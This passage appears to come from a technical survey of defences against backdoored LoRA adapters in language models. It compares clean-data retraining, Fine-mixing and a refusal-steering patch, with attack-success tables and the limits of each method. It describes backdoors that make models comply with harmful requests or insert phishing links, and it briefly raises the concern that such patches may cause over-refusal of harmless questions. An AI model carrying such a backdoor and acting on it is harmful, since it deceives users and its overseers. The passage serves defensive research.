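A user who suspects a backdoor but wants to keep the adapter can train it further on clean data. Luong and Chen found that LoRA training left a backdoor in the frozen base model almost intact, but a backdoor in the adapter is in weights that the user can change. Sun and colleagues tested further training with 5,000 clean reviews on a Llama 2 7B adapter that classified film reviews.

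Ordinary further training cut attack success from 100% to 9.8% and accuracy from 96.9% to 93.9%. Fine-mixing, which also blends the suspect weights with the clean original ones, did better on both measures, with 7.2% attack success and 96.1% accuracy. The measured success rate was 4.6% without an attack, so Fine-mixing left little of the backdoor.

For further training to remove a backdoor, the clean data must involve the behaviour that the backdoor changed. In *LoRA-Patch*, training on a small set of clean maths problems, which give the model no practice in refusing requests, did not weaken backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests. On Llama 3 8B, average attack success was 77% before this training and 78% after.

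### Steering the model back towards refusal

*LoRA-Patch* leaves the adapter's weights alone and corrects the model's internal vectors while it runs.

1. Run the base model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. At each of the last eight layers, subtract the average internal vector for the harmless requests from the average for the harmful ones. The difference is the model's "refusal direction" at that layer.
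2. Do the same with the adapter loaded.
3. Scale both directions to length 1, giving $b$ for the base model and $c$ for the adapted one. Take the part of $c$ that is perpendicular to $b$, and scale it to length 1 as well, giving $\hat o$.
4. Whenever the model generates text, add a fixed amount of each to the internal vector $h$:

$$\hat h=h+1.1\,b+0.6\,\hat o$$

The main term makes the later layers process every input a little more like a harmful request, so the model is more likely to refuse. The second term adjusts this effect for how the adapter has changed the model. Building the patch took about 15 seconds on Llama 3 8B, and the user doesn't need the trigger or any poisoned examples.

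The tests used rank-32 adapters trained on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with 5% of the data poisoned. All five attacks were designed to make the model comply with harmful requests. A second round used adapters for CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The table gives averages over the attacks, before and after the patch.

| Base model | Attack success, maths adapters | Maths accuracy | Attack success, CommonsenseQA adapters |
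|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77% → 39% | 72% → 70% | 74% → 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% → 40% | 71% → 69% | 75% → 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 78% → 50% | 60% → 57% | 79% → 71% |

The patch beat the three other defences in the comparison, which hardly changed attack success, but it leaves a lot of the backdoor in place. In Li's tests, the original Mistral already complied with most harmful requests. If the version here is similar, that may explain the patch's weak results on Mistral, because much of the compliance it has to suppress doesn't come from the backdoor and the base model has little refusal behaviour to restore.

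A user could improve on these figures with little effort by using general instructions as the harmless requests, instead of the maths problems used in the main tests. This change lowered average attack success on Llama 3 8B to 23%, with maths accuracy at 71%. The results also depend on which layers are steered. Steering only the last four layers left one attack at 64% success, while steering all layers reduced maths accuracy to zero. The patch is also less effective against an attacker who anticipates it during training. In that test, the average relative reduction in attack success fell from 56% to 22%.

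The patch appears to reduce performance in normal use only slightly. Maths accuracy fell by one to three points on backdoored adapters and changed by less than two points on clean ones. But a model has no reason to refuse a maths problem or a question about everyday objects, so these tests would hardly show whether the patch makes a model refuse harmless requests that merely sound risky, such as a question about which household cleaners are dangerous to mix.

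The method is also suited only to backdoors that change how a model treats harmful requests. In *LoRA-Patch*, the refusal directions of five backdoored adapters differed more from the base model's than those of a clean maths adapter did. The clean adapter was presumably trained without harmful requests, so the difference may show only that the others were trained on them. A backdoor that makes a summariser write about tumour lysis syndrome, or an assistant insert a phishing link, need not change how the model treats harmful requests, so pushing the model towards refusal would give no particular protection against it.
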